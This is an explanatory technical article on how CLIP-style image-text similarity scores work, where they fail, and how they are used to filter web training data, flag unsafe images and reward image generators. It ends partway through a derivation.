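# How CLIP-Style Image-Text Scores Select Training Data, Flag Unsafe Images and Reward Image Generators

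## What a contrastive encoder computes and where its scores are used

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on images and the text that accompanied them on the web, so that an image and its text get similar embeddings. A pair of networks that works this way is called a contrastive encoder. Google's SigLIP is another, and several groups have trained open copies of CLIP.

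A contrastive encoder takes an image and a text and outputs a score for how well they match. OpenAI built CLIP for research on image classification, but its scores also proved useful for sorting images in bulk. People who assemble training data use them to decide which scraped images to keep. Others train small classifiers on the encoder's embeddings to pick out unsafe or attractive images. Developers of image generators train the generator itself to make images that score highly. A scorer is any model whose score determines what someone keeps, flags or rewards.

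### How the training works

OpenAI gathered about 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP and never released them. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI looked for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 search queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query to cover many subjects. The text came from the web page and could be a caption, a title or a short description.

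Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The image network produces an embedding $x_i$ for each image, the text network an embedding $y_j$ for each text, and the program scales every embedding to length 1. It then compares every image in the batch with every text, which makes about a billion comparisons, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for a batch of $N$ pairs

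$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{a\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{a\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{a\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{a\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the right text among all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for a given text. Each training step adjusts both networks to raise the products $x_i\cdot y_i$ of true pairs relative to all the others. The multiplier $a$ sets how strongly small differences between products affect the probabilities. Training also raises $a$ from about 14 to about 100, where OpenAI capped it.

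This loss treats every other text in the batch as wrong for the image. That is false when the batch contains two photographs of Labradors and either caption fits both. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption "usually noisy and imperfect", but its model, SigLIP, keeps it. SigLIP classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or not, rather than choosing one text among many. It uses a logistic function of $a\,x_i\cdot y_j+b$, where $b$ is a learned offset.

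### From two vectors to a score

The similarity score of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is their product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

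Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 512. An image has the embedding $(3, 4)$, with length 5. Caption A has the embedding $(35, -12)$, with length 37, and caption B has $(12, -5)$, with length 13. The dot product of the image and A is $105-48=57$, so the cosine is $57/185\approx0.308$. For B, the dot product is $36-20=16$ and the cosine is $16/65\approx0.246$. Both captions are at wide angles to the image, 72 and 76 degrees. A filter that keeps pairs with a cosine above 0.28 would keep the image with caption A and discard it with caption B.

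Many papers report a rescaled version. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted a way to grade machine-written captions without human-written ones to compare them with, and defined

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(v,c),\,0)$$

In the example, caption A gets 0.77 and caption B gets 0.62. The measure was originally meant for rating captions, and on a set of 17,000 expert ratings its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best earlier metric scored 50.1, although it used human captions as references and this measure did not.

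The factor of 2.5 only changes the scale of the scores. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and their values ran from about zero to about 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores between 0 and 1. They also warned that this factor suits one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and that other versions could have a different spread. A threshold therefore means little without knowing which encoder produced the scores and on which scale. For example, a cosine of 0.28 is a CLIPScore of 0.7, and some papers multiply the cosine by 100 and report it as 28.

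### Why real scores are low

The loss explains much of why the top value is only 0.4, even though the model is trained to bring true pairs together. The right text only has to be closer to the image than the other texts in the batch are. With $a$ at 100, the gap of 0.062 between captions A and B becomes a factor of $e^{6.2}$, or about 490. If those were the only two texts in the batch, the encoder would already give the right one a probability of 99.8%, and moving it closer to the image would barely reduce the loss.

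Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) describe how it arises in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*. The image and text networks start with random weights, which place their outputs in two different narrow cones. Training then pulls true pairs together and pushes other combinations apart, but these forces balance while the cosine similarity of true pairs is still far below 1.

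Papers disagree on what causes this gap. In *Cross the Gap* (2025), fine-tuning CLIP with the multiplier $a$ at 1 instead of 100 closed the gap, but smaller multipliers (higher temperatures) also made the model worse at its usual tasks. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) hypothesizes that the cause is the form of the loss, with its two independent encoders, rather than the multiplier or the starting weights. Whatever the cause, anyone who sets a threshold has to work within the resulting narrow band of scores.

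*SD-MAR* (2026) shows how narrow the range of scores can be. Its developers generated 6,001 image pairs for a reasoning dataset and used CLIP to check the edited images against their prompts. Although a generator had made these images to fit the text, the average scores in the dataset's three parts, apparently cosines times 100, were 21.9, 25.0 and 22.3, and the highest were 29.0, 31.3 and 27.0. The developers' cut-off of 15 removed six pairs. A cut-off of 28, around the level that builders of large web datasets have chosen, would have removed the entire third part.

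### The score as a log-ratio

The score an ideal encoder would give is known precisely. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived it for the general form of this contrastive loss, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) set it out for CLIP and SigLIP.

Take one image $i$ and $N$ texts. One text came with the image, so it is a draw from $p(t\mid i)$, the distribution of texts that accompany such an image. The others are draws from $p(t)$, the distribution of texts in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text $k$ is the one that came with the image is

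$$\frac{r(i,t_k)}{\sum_{j} r(i,t_j)},\qquad r(i,t)=\frac{p(t\mid i)}{p(t)}=\frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)}$$

The fraction inside CLIP's loss has exactly this shape, with $e^{a\cos}$ where $r$ stands. The loss is therefore lowest when the two are proportional, which means

$$a\cos(i,t)=\log\frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

The ratio compares how often the image and the text occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

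Imagine a crawl of a million pairs with 1,000 beach photographs, 2,000 texts that contain the word "paradise", and 200 pairs that have both. Chance alone would produce two such pairs. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, which at $a=100$ adds 0.046 to the cosine. Whether any of the beaches is pleasant has no place in the calculation. A flattering caption counts for as much as an accurate one if web pages use it as often, and an accurate description that nobody writes gets no credit. (The arithmetic also helps to account for the narrow band. Even a pairing a million times more common than chance adds only 0.14.)

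*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loss running in one direction fixes the ratio only up to a factor that may differ from one item to the next. If CLIP had this defect in full, a score of 0.28 for one image would not mean the same as 0.28 for another, and it would make little sense to use a single threshold for a whole dataset. CLIP's loss runs in both directions, and an encoder that was ideal in both could be off only by a constant shared by all pairs. Real encoders are not ideal, so some variation between items probably remains.

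"Chance" here refers to the encoder's own training data, and Uchiyama and colleagues list as a limitation that biases in that data carry over into the ratios. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP says the data lean towards developed nations and towards younger, male internet users. Open copies of CLIP do not provide an independent check, because many were trained on the open LAION datasets. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) both point out that these datasets contain only pairs that had passed a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP.

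### Three ways to make a scorer

Using the raw similarity as the score takes the least work. *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline for synthetic training images, can optionally compute CLIPScore between each image and its caption and drop low-scoring pairs. The text can also be something other than a caption. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses SigLIP 2 to compare each candidate image with phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph" and with a set of negative phrases, then averages the cosine similarities for each set and converts the two averages into a probability. This method uses no human ratings. On the log-ratio reading, its beauty score reflects which images appear alongside the word "beautiful" on the web.

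A developer who has human labels can freeze the encoder and train a head, a small classifier or regressor that takes the embedding as input. The simplest head computes $w\cdot x+b$, where $x$ is the image embedding and the weights $w$ and offset $b$ are fitted to the labels. This is nearly the same operation as the similarity score, with $w$ in place of the text embedding. Heads are quick to train and run, but they can't recover information that the encoder left out of the embedding. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which BlendFusion uses alongside CLIPScore, is a head, and so are several safety classifiers.

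The most expensive method changes the encoder itself. Developers show people two images made from the same prompt, record which they choose, and continue training CLIP until the chosen image tends to have the higher similarity to the prompt. PickScore and HPS are preference reward models of this kind.

### From web crawl to image generator

Developers use all three kinds of scorer to build an image generator. They use raw similarity mostly on the initial pool of crawled image-text pairs, to remove those whose text has little to do with the image. They apply heads at the same stage or soon after, using safety classifiers to remove sexual or violent images and aesthetic predictors to remove dull ones. Developers often filter more strictly as training goes on. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raised the minimum aesthetic score from 3.0 in the early, low-resolution stage to 4.6 later, and added another aesthetic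 model in the last stages.

The next stage may be fine-tuning on a smaller, more polished dataset. *Fine-T2I* (2026) kept only synthetic images that scored above 5.5 on an aesthetic predictor. It also tried using two HPS models to check whether image and prompt agreed, but found them too lenient. Preference reward models are mainly used later, when the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator towards images that score higher. A safety classifier may then be used again to check the finished product's output.

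Contrastive encoders are no longer the only models used for this work. Fine-T2I checks image-text agreement with a vision-language judge, a generative model that takes an image and answers questions about it, and the two filters together removed about 70% of the pairs. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used such a judge to grade every image from 0 to 100 on four qualities, and rules based on those grades kept 46% of one photograph collection and 45% of another. BlendFusion and WaiT for the Signal, from the same year, still rely on contrastive encoders.

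A person using the finished generator sees neither the filters, which run before training begins, nor the reward model, which is dropped when training ends. Product documents seldom name either, and technical reports can be brief. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes its safety classifier, aesthetic model and watermark detector in one sentence each. *WeLM-Image* (2026) reports training its own aesthetic scorer on pairwise preferences and applying it to a pool of 0.6 billion images. The report shows how the scores are distributed but describes the scorer only as an internal model, so outsiders cannot run or test it.

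Little in CLIP's model card points to this role. In the card, OpenAI put "any deployed use case of the model", commercial or not, out of scope, advised against even restricted image search without thorough testing for the task, and limited use to English. Released products may often contain no CLIP code, but an image generator without any can still have been trained only on images that passed a CLIP filter. The copy of the model with this card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows about 6.4 million downloads in a month.

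## What the similarity score misses or misreads

CLIP often scores a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle as highly with the caption "an orange triangle and a blue square" as with the correct one. The wrong caption names the right colours and shapes but pairs them incorrectly. Researchers have found similar errors with numbers, positions and negation, and a different kind of error with writing inside images. Encoders from 2025 and 2026 still make most of these errors.

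### Word order and attributes

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes the usual test, which compares an image's score with its caption to its score with a version of the caption whose attributes are swapped. An encoder that treats a caption as an unordered collection of words, a "bag of words", can only guess which caption is correct. ARO, a 2023 benchmark, contains 28,748 such comparisons, including "a crouching cat and an open door" against "an open cat and a crouching door", an example given in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026). CLIP behaved like a bag of words on this kind of test, and the 2025 paper reproduced the result. It attributes the failure to the matching of image to text, because neither the image embedding nor the text embedding behaved that way on its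 own.

Newer encoders seem to do better. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) ran 22 encoders on older tests and on a stricter one of their own. On SugarCrepe, a 2023 test with more fluent wrong captions, a small version of the original CLIP chose correctly 78.6% of the time, and SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, did so 84.3% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. But *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) calls SugarCrepe hackable, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that encoders can exploit differences in wording. It adds that several methods tested on SugarCrepe were trained on the same photo collection that the test's images come from.

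For the stricter test, Delisle and Perona generated 80 realistic scenes and 1,776 edited versions, each with one change, such as a red tin turned blue. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average. In several older tests, the two images differ in about 97% of their pixels, so an encoder can succeed by using unrelated differences between the scenes. Each case has two images and two captions, giving four similarity scores. The encoder passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Of the 24 ways to order four scores, 4 meet this condition, so random scores would pass 16.7% of the time.

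None of the 22 encoders reached that level overall. The table gives the percentage of cases passed by two encoders and by the best of the 14 that Delisle and Perona report in detail.

| Change between the two images | CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | SigLIP 2 SO400M (2025) | Best of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object's colour | 20.4 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| Two objects swap colours | 2.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| Number of objects | 1.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
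| Object present or absent | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| One object's position | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Two objects swap positions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All 16 kinds of edit | 4.4 | 13.9 | 13.9 |

Encoders can often detect that a colour is present, but seldom which object has it. On colour swaps, 21 of the 22 encoders tested each passed at most 5.8% of cases. The exception was DreamLIP, whose developers trained it on detailed machine-written captions.

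Scores this far below chance can arise when an encoder scores the same caption higher for both images. This is a simpler explanation than Delisle and Perona's, which is that encoders systematically favour the wrong assignment. Suppose the two images are nearly identical and the encoder scores one caption 0.02 higher than the other for both. It will mismatch one image every time and fail every case, without favouring the wrong assignment. The 16.7% figure assumes four unrelated scores, but here they are closely related.

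The encoder may also hold information that a single comparison doesn't use. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that the base version of SigLIP 2 passed 2.8% of the colour cases in a controlled test with the same scoring rule. The researchers then cut each image into crops and each caption into phrases, matched phrases to crops and combined the results. The best version of this method passed 95.4% of the colour cases, with no retraining.

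### Numbers and positions

The same method improved counting much less. SigLIP 2 rose from 5.2% to only 21.3% on the quantity cases, perhaps because a crop may show only some of the objects. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) had already found that CLIP models they trained on filtered web data did little better than random guessing at counting objects in computer-rendered scenes.

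What's Up, another 2023 test, covers simple spatial relations between two objects. Delisle and Perona broke down the original CLIP's results by preposition. When the correct word was "on", CLIP chose it over "under" 92.2% of the time, but when the correct word was "under", it was right only 22.3% of the time. The figures were 90.7% for "left of" and 11.2% for "right of", and 80.4% for "in front of" and 10.8% for "behind". CLIP mostly gave the same word the higher score whatever the picture showed, so its average was 51.2%, about what guessing would produce. Under the four-score rule, CLIP passed 2.2% of What's Up cases and SigLIP 2 passed 4.2%.

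### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a negation test that is larger and more naturally worded than earlier ones, which used fixed sentence templates. In one part, the encoder chooses the correct description of an image from four. On photographs from a standard collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the image contained, but 3% of the time when it stated what the image lacked.

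CLIP did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because some of the wrong descriptions name objects that are in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, the false sentence "This image does not include a dog" tends to score higher than the true sentence "This image does not include a cat" because it mentions a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Larger versions of CLIP and SigLIP did no better overall, and ConCLIP, an encoder trained on negated captions, didn't beat the original CLIP either.

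Fine-tuning on millions of synthetic negated captions helped more, raising recall on negated searches by 10%. General-purpose encoders still handle negation poorly. In the 2026 test, the three versions of SigLIP 2 passed between 1.0% and 2.9% of the "present or absent" cases, in which one caption has the form "no [object]".

### Why the training task permits these errors

If the score is read as a log-ratio, an ideal encoder would get most of these cases right, because pictures of orange squares and blue triangles appear more often with the correct caption than with the swapped one. But training seldom penalises an encoder for missing the difference. The other texts in a random batch from the web might describe a recipe, a used car and a wedding, so the encoder can find the right caption from the words "square" and "triangle", whatever their order.

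Suppose a batch of 32,768 pairs contains two that differ only in which object has which colour. An encoder that can't tell those two apart but separates everything else perfectly gives the correct match a probability of one half in four cases, two from image to text and two from text to image. This adds $4\log 2/65{,}536$, or about 0.00004, to the loss, while guessing at random throughout would give a loss of 10.4. SigLIP takes its mismatched pairs from the same kind of batch, so it has the same problem.

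Negation is rare in the training data, and most comparisons don't require understanding it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that it appears in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarcity can't fully explain why encoders handle negation badly, since encoders trained on negated captions still do. It attributes the problem to the way the loss defines a match.

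Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, go further and argue that no training data could fix the problem. They require an image of two objects to match each object's name better than the name of anything absent. The embedding that does this best is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1. If attributes add up in the same way, the sum of red, cube, blue and sphere is the same whichever object is red. They conclude from such arguments that an encoder with one vector per item and cosine scoring can't represent basic content together with attribute binding, spatial relations or negation.

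The proof relies on each embedding sitting exactly at that best position. Many nearby embeddings would also satisfy the requirement, and small differences between them could record which object is red. DreamLIP's 18.6% on colour swaps is low, but it suggests that a single vector can carry some of this information. The geometry probably makes binding hard to learn rather than impossible.

Vision-language judges avoid this limit because they process the image and the text together. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 cases from Delisle and Perona's test, three times the best encoder's rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 12.0% and 13.0%. The order of the options also affected the judges' answers, so Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

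### Writing inside the image

CLIP can recognize text in images, so a picture that contains the words of its caption tends to score high whatever else it shows. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION's data by hand and found writing that matched the caption in about 40% of the images. In 20.7% of the images, the writing was the only thing that matched, as on many book covers.

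*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measured how writing in an image affects its score. A text detector found writing in 54.6% of the roughly two billion images in LAION-2B. All these images had already passed a CLIP filter, so writing is probably less common in the raw pool. The images with writing had an average cosine of 0.3358 with their captions, which fell to 0.2974 when the researchers painted over the writing. Painting over similarly shaped areas at random places lowered it only to 0.3260, so damage to the image explains little of the drop. The remaining difference of about 0.03 is large for a score with such a narrow useful range. Some images scored higher without their writing, presumably because the writing was unrelated to the caption.

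T-MARS, short for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, corrects for this in three steps:

1. A detector finds the areas of the image that contain writing, without reading it.
2. The program fills each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP compares the masked image with the original caption, and the filter discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

Training then uses the original, unmasked images. On the 500 hand-sorted pairs, the method removed 95 of the 103 in which only the writing matched. It also removed many useful images, including 50 of the 96 in which both the writing and the picture matched and 76 of the 234 that matched visually and contained no writing.

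Maini and colleagues also tested whether removing the targeted pairs was justified. They added different kinds of pairs to a small training set and measured how accurately the resulting model classified images. Pairs in which only the writing in the image matched the caption hurt accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption. Images with relevant visual content improved accuracy by similar amounts with or without writing. The team's filtering method, T-MARS, was also tested in DataComp, a contest in which entrants select training data from a fixed pool and the training procedure is the same for everyone. A model trained on the T-MARS selection classified 33.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 27.3% for ordinary similarity filtering.

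Yu and colleagues found a correction that takes less computation and needs no text detector. They mirror the image before scoring it. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored copies of its images, so CLIP reads reversed writing poorly but still recognizes a mirrored dog. Flipping one image that was mostly writing lowered its score from 0.478 to 0.144. The flipped score selected better training data than the ordinary one when they kept 40% of the pool or less. This correction would probably fail with an encoder trained on mirrored images.

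Neither correction suits every purpose, because some models need to read text in images. Yu and colleagues found that models trained on their filtered data recognised digits poorly, so they had to add 1.6 million images containing digits to fix this.

People can also alter an image to raise its score without making it match the text any better. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rise of 27.3%. Some encoders resist such changes better than others. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder that still detected unsafe images with 75% accuracy after the images were altered, compared with less than 40% for the alternatives.

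### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

These faults matter if they consistently push scores in one direction. Confusion about which object is red probably raises some scores and lowers others, so over millions of pairs it should leave a dataset's mix of images mostly unchanged. If such errors were independent and typically about 0.01, their average over a million pairs would be about 0.00001. But writing in an image that matches the caption raises the score by about 0.03, and averaging over more pairs does not shrink that effect. This can lift a pair that would score 0.26 without the writing above a threshold of 0.28, which happens far more often with book covers and advertisements than with landscapes.

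The fixed biases towards "on" and "left of" are also systematic, as is affirmation bias. Negated captions are too rare for affirmation bias to change a web dataset much, but it can ruin a search for "a beach with no people". When a user ranks only a handful of images, random errors don't average out, and even one can put the wrong image first.

Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs also stops random errors from cancelling out, because pairs that scored too high by chance are more likely to be kept. Systematic errors grow in the same way. Images full of writing dominate the top 5% of LAION-2B by similarity, and Yu and colleagues saw the clearest gains from flipping images when they kept only the top 10% or 20%. Training a generator to raise its score is an even stronger form of selection.

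One partial remedy is to adjust each pair's score for how similar its image and text are to other items in a batch. *Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) includes one such score, NegCLIPLoss, among the filtering methods it compares. The adjustment should reduce the advantage of images or captions that score high whatever they are paired with. It would do little about writing inside an image, which raises the score mainly when the caption repeats it.

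## Filtering web data by a similarity threshold

A similarity filter keeps an image-text pair only if its similarity score passes a threshold. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, used one to reduce about 50 billion scraped pairs to just under 6 billion. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, trained it on parts of the filtered data.

### From a web page to a dataset

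Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how LAION built the dataset:

1. **Crawl.** Common Crawl, an organization that archives the public web, publishes a snapshot about once a month. LAION searched the code of the archived pages for images with alt-text, a short text that stands in for an image when a browser can't display it. Screen readers speak alt-text aloud, and search engines use it to index pages.
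2. **Language.** A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages and no clear language. The third group consists largely of short texts such as the names of products and places.
3. **Cleaning.** After downloading the images, LAION dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It also dropped images that were very large, redundant or possibly malicious.
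4. **Scoring.** OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scored each image against its English text, and a multilingual version of CLIP handled the other texts.
5. **Cut.** LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26.

The threshold removed around 90% of the images. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion have English text. LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from 2021, used a stricter threshold of 0.3. LAION published each remaining pair's score, so users can apply a stricter threshold themselves, but they can't recover the discarded pairs from the dataset.

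OpenAI released larger, better versions of CLIP after LAION had begun scoring its dataset with ViT-B/32. LAION kept the smaller encoder to score the whole dataset the same way.

Filtering is useful because alt-text often doesn't describe the image. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) gives the example of a bicycle picture with the alt-text "IMG_2187.jpg". It also shows a random sample of ten pairs that passed a similarity filter. Most of the texts name products, such as "Porsche Cayman S", "Tripod Delphin TPX3 Silver" and "Football Manager 2016".

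### How much a threshold keeps

Gadre and colleagues assembled a pool of pairs without a similarity filter, so it shows how scores are spread before the cut, which LAION's published data can't. They found about 88 billion candidate pairs in Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They removed images and texts that classifiers marked as unsafe, along with near-copies of the images they planned to test on, and then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random.

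The table gives the thresholds that keep a given share of it with two of OpenAI's encoders.

| Share of pairs kept | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 40% | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

With ViT-B/32, 80% of the pairs score between 0.193 and 0.325, so lowering the threshold by just 0.018, from 0.281 to 0.263, admits another 1.28 billion pairs. That change is smaller than the roughly 0.03 a pair gains when writing in the image matches the caption.

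A similarity threshold of 0.28 keeps about 30% of this pool with ViT-B/32 but between 10% and 20% with ViT-L/14. LAION's rule for English pairs, which combines the 0.28 threshold on ViT-B/32 with a language filter, keeps about 10%.

### Testing the threshold

Gadre and colleagues assembled the pool for DataComp, the data-selection contest whose entries included T-MARS. Before DataComp, researchers could not easily tell whether a better model came from better data, a different architecture or more computing power. The contest's standard program tests each new CLIP model on 38 tasks without training it on them. To classify an image, the model picks the class whose name has the embedding most similar to the image's. The best-known task is ImageNet, in which the model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

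The contest has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. At each scale, the model trains on as many pairs as the pool contains, counting repeats. It therefore goes through a subset with a quarter of the pairs four times, so a strict filter does not reduce computing time. One run at the largest scale took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors.

Gadre and colleagues tried several thresholds at the second-largest scale. Rows marked "top" use ViT-L/14 scores, and all results are percentages. Retrieval covers three tasks that match images with texts.

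| Training data | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Random 10% | 42.6 | 39.6 | 44.2 |
| Top 50% | 54.8 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| Top 40% | 56.4 | 46.8 | 52.9 |
| Top 30% | 57.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Top 20% | 57.0 | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| Top 10% | 52.8 | 41.3 | 48.6 |

A model trained on the highest-scoring half of the pool performs much better than one trained on the whole pool. Random subsets don't produce this gain, so it comes from which pairs the filter keeps. A threshold that is too strict loses much of this gain. Going from the top 30% to the top 10% lowers ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and puts retrieval slightly below the unfiltered result. With the pool of 128 million pairs, a model trained about 33 times on each pair in the top 3% reached 6.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% for one trained on the whole pool.

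At the largest scale, ImageNet accuracy was 72.3% without a filter, 76.1% when keeping the top 20%, 76.8% with the top 25% and 76.4% with the top 30%. The best of these filters raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 12 points at the next smaller scale.

The best threshold depends on the measure. At the largest scale, keeping the top 25% gives slightly better results on ImageNet, but keeping the top 30% gives a higher average across all 38 tasks (65.0 versus 63.7). At the second-largest scale, retrieval is best with the top 50%. Gadre and colleagues settled on 30%, which corresponds to a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.281 for ViT-B/32 and 0.243 for ViT-L/14. They chose it by comparing benchmark results, so "good data" here means data that trains a CLIP model to do well on these particular tests. The average gives every task equal weight, including ImageNet, reading handwritten digits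 and spotting tumours in tissue slides. The same experiment with tasks that test other abilities could support a different threshold.

DataComp's best dataset, DataComp-1B, contains the 1.4 billion pairs that passed both the 30% cut and a filter based on ImageNet. For the second filter, DataComp grouped the pool's images into 100,000 clusters by their embeddings and kept a cluster only if it was the closest one to at least one ImageNet training image. A model trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute. The average over all tasks rose less, from 65.0 with the 30% cut alone to 66.3 with both filters.

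The best cut also depends on how long training lasts. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, used the 11.49 million pairs from the smallest pool that were still online. With the standard amount of training, the 30% of pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored highest gave an average of 15.8, compared with 13.5 for the whole pool. With eight times as much training, the filtered data did worse than the whole pool, averaging 17.3 compared with 19.0. By then the model had seen each pair that passed the filter about 30 times. The averages varied by around one point between repeated runs. ImageNet accuracy varied much less, and after the longer training it was also lower with the filtered data, at 7.3% compared with 9.0%.

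### Why throwing data away can help

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, explain the benefit with a simplified model of web data. A list of $r$ hidden numbers, $z$, represents the content of an image, and another list, $\tilde z$, represents the content of its text. The encoder sees only vectors that mix these contents with noise:

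$$x=Uz+\xi,\qquad \tilde x=\tilde U\tilde z+\tilde\xi$$

A share $\eta$ of the pairs is clean, meaning that the image and text have the same content ($z=\tilde z$). In the rest, the two contents are independent, as if the text belonged to another image. The goal of training on $n$ pairs is to estimate $U$ and $\tilde U$, the rules that connect content to images and to text.

For a linear encoder, training amounts to averaging the products $x\tilde x^\top$ over the data. Clean pairs contribute $U\tilde U^\top$ on average and mismatched pairs contribute zero, so the signal has size $\eta$. Mismatched pairs still add random variation, and the total variation shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. The error is the variation divided by the signal. Leaving out constants,

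$$\text{error without a filter}\approx\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt n},\qquad \text{error with a perfect filter}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta n}}$$

The second formula follows from the first, since a perfect filter leaves $\eta n$ pairs, all of them clean. If one pair in four is clean, the error is $4/\sqrt n$ without the filter and $2/\sqrt n$ with it. Reaching the lower error without the filter would take four times as many pairs.

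Pareek and colleagues prove that an imperfect filter can do as well as a perfect one, up to constants. Their procedure trains an encoder on half the unfiltered data, uses it to score the other half, and trains a second encoder on the pairs that score above a threshold. When few pairs are clean, the error can even fall to about $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the value of $\eta$, because some mismatched pairs fit by luck. For example, a photograph of a dog paired with a text about another dog scores high and is useful for training.

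The proof assumes linear encoders, mismatches that occur at random, and the best choice of threshold. Random mismatches are the least realistic of these assumptions for web data. Encoders systematically give high scores to images that contain the words of their captions, and the proof's model of the data doesn't include this bias. The theory explains why a filter can improve accuracy overall, but it doesn't predict which kinds of correct pairs a real encoder will wrongly reject.

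### A better classifier can be a worse filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it selected training data. To compare the filters, they used a range of CLIP models to filter the 128-million pool and trained a new model on each selection. One filtered as well as OpenAI's models despite having ImageNet accuracy about 30% lower.

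How well a filter worked depended on the data it was trained on. Fang and colleagues trained a series of filters on 10 million image-text pairs each. The first used only Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images whose makers had screened the alt-text. For the others, they replaced a growing share of it with unfiltered web pairs. As that share grew, the filters' accuracy on ImageNet declined gradually, but their performance as filters dropped sharply with even a small share of unfiltered pairs. The data they then selected was only slightly better than unselected data.

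The log-ratio reading of the score offers a partial explanation. Suppose that $r$ is how many times more often an image and a text occur together in clean data than by chance. If a share $\eta$ of an encoder's training pairs is clean and the rest are random combinations, the ideal encoder learns

$$\log\bigl(\eta r+1-\eta\bigr)$$

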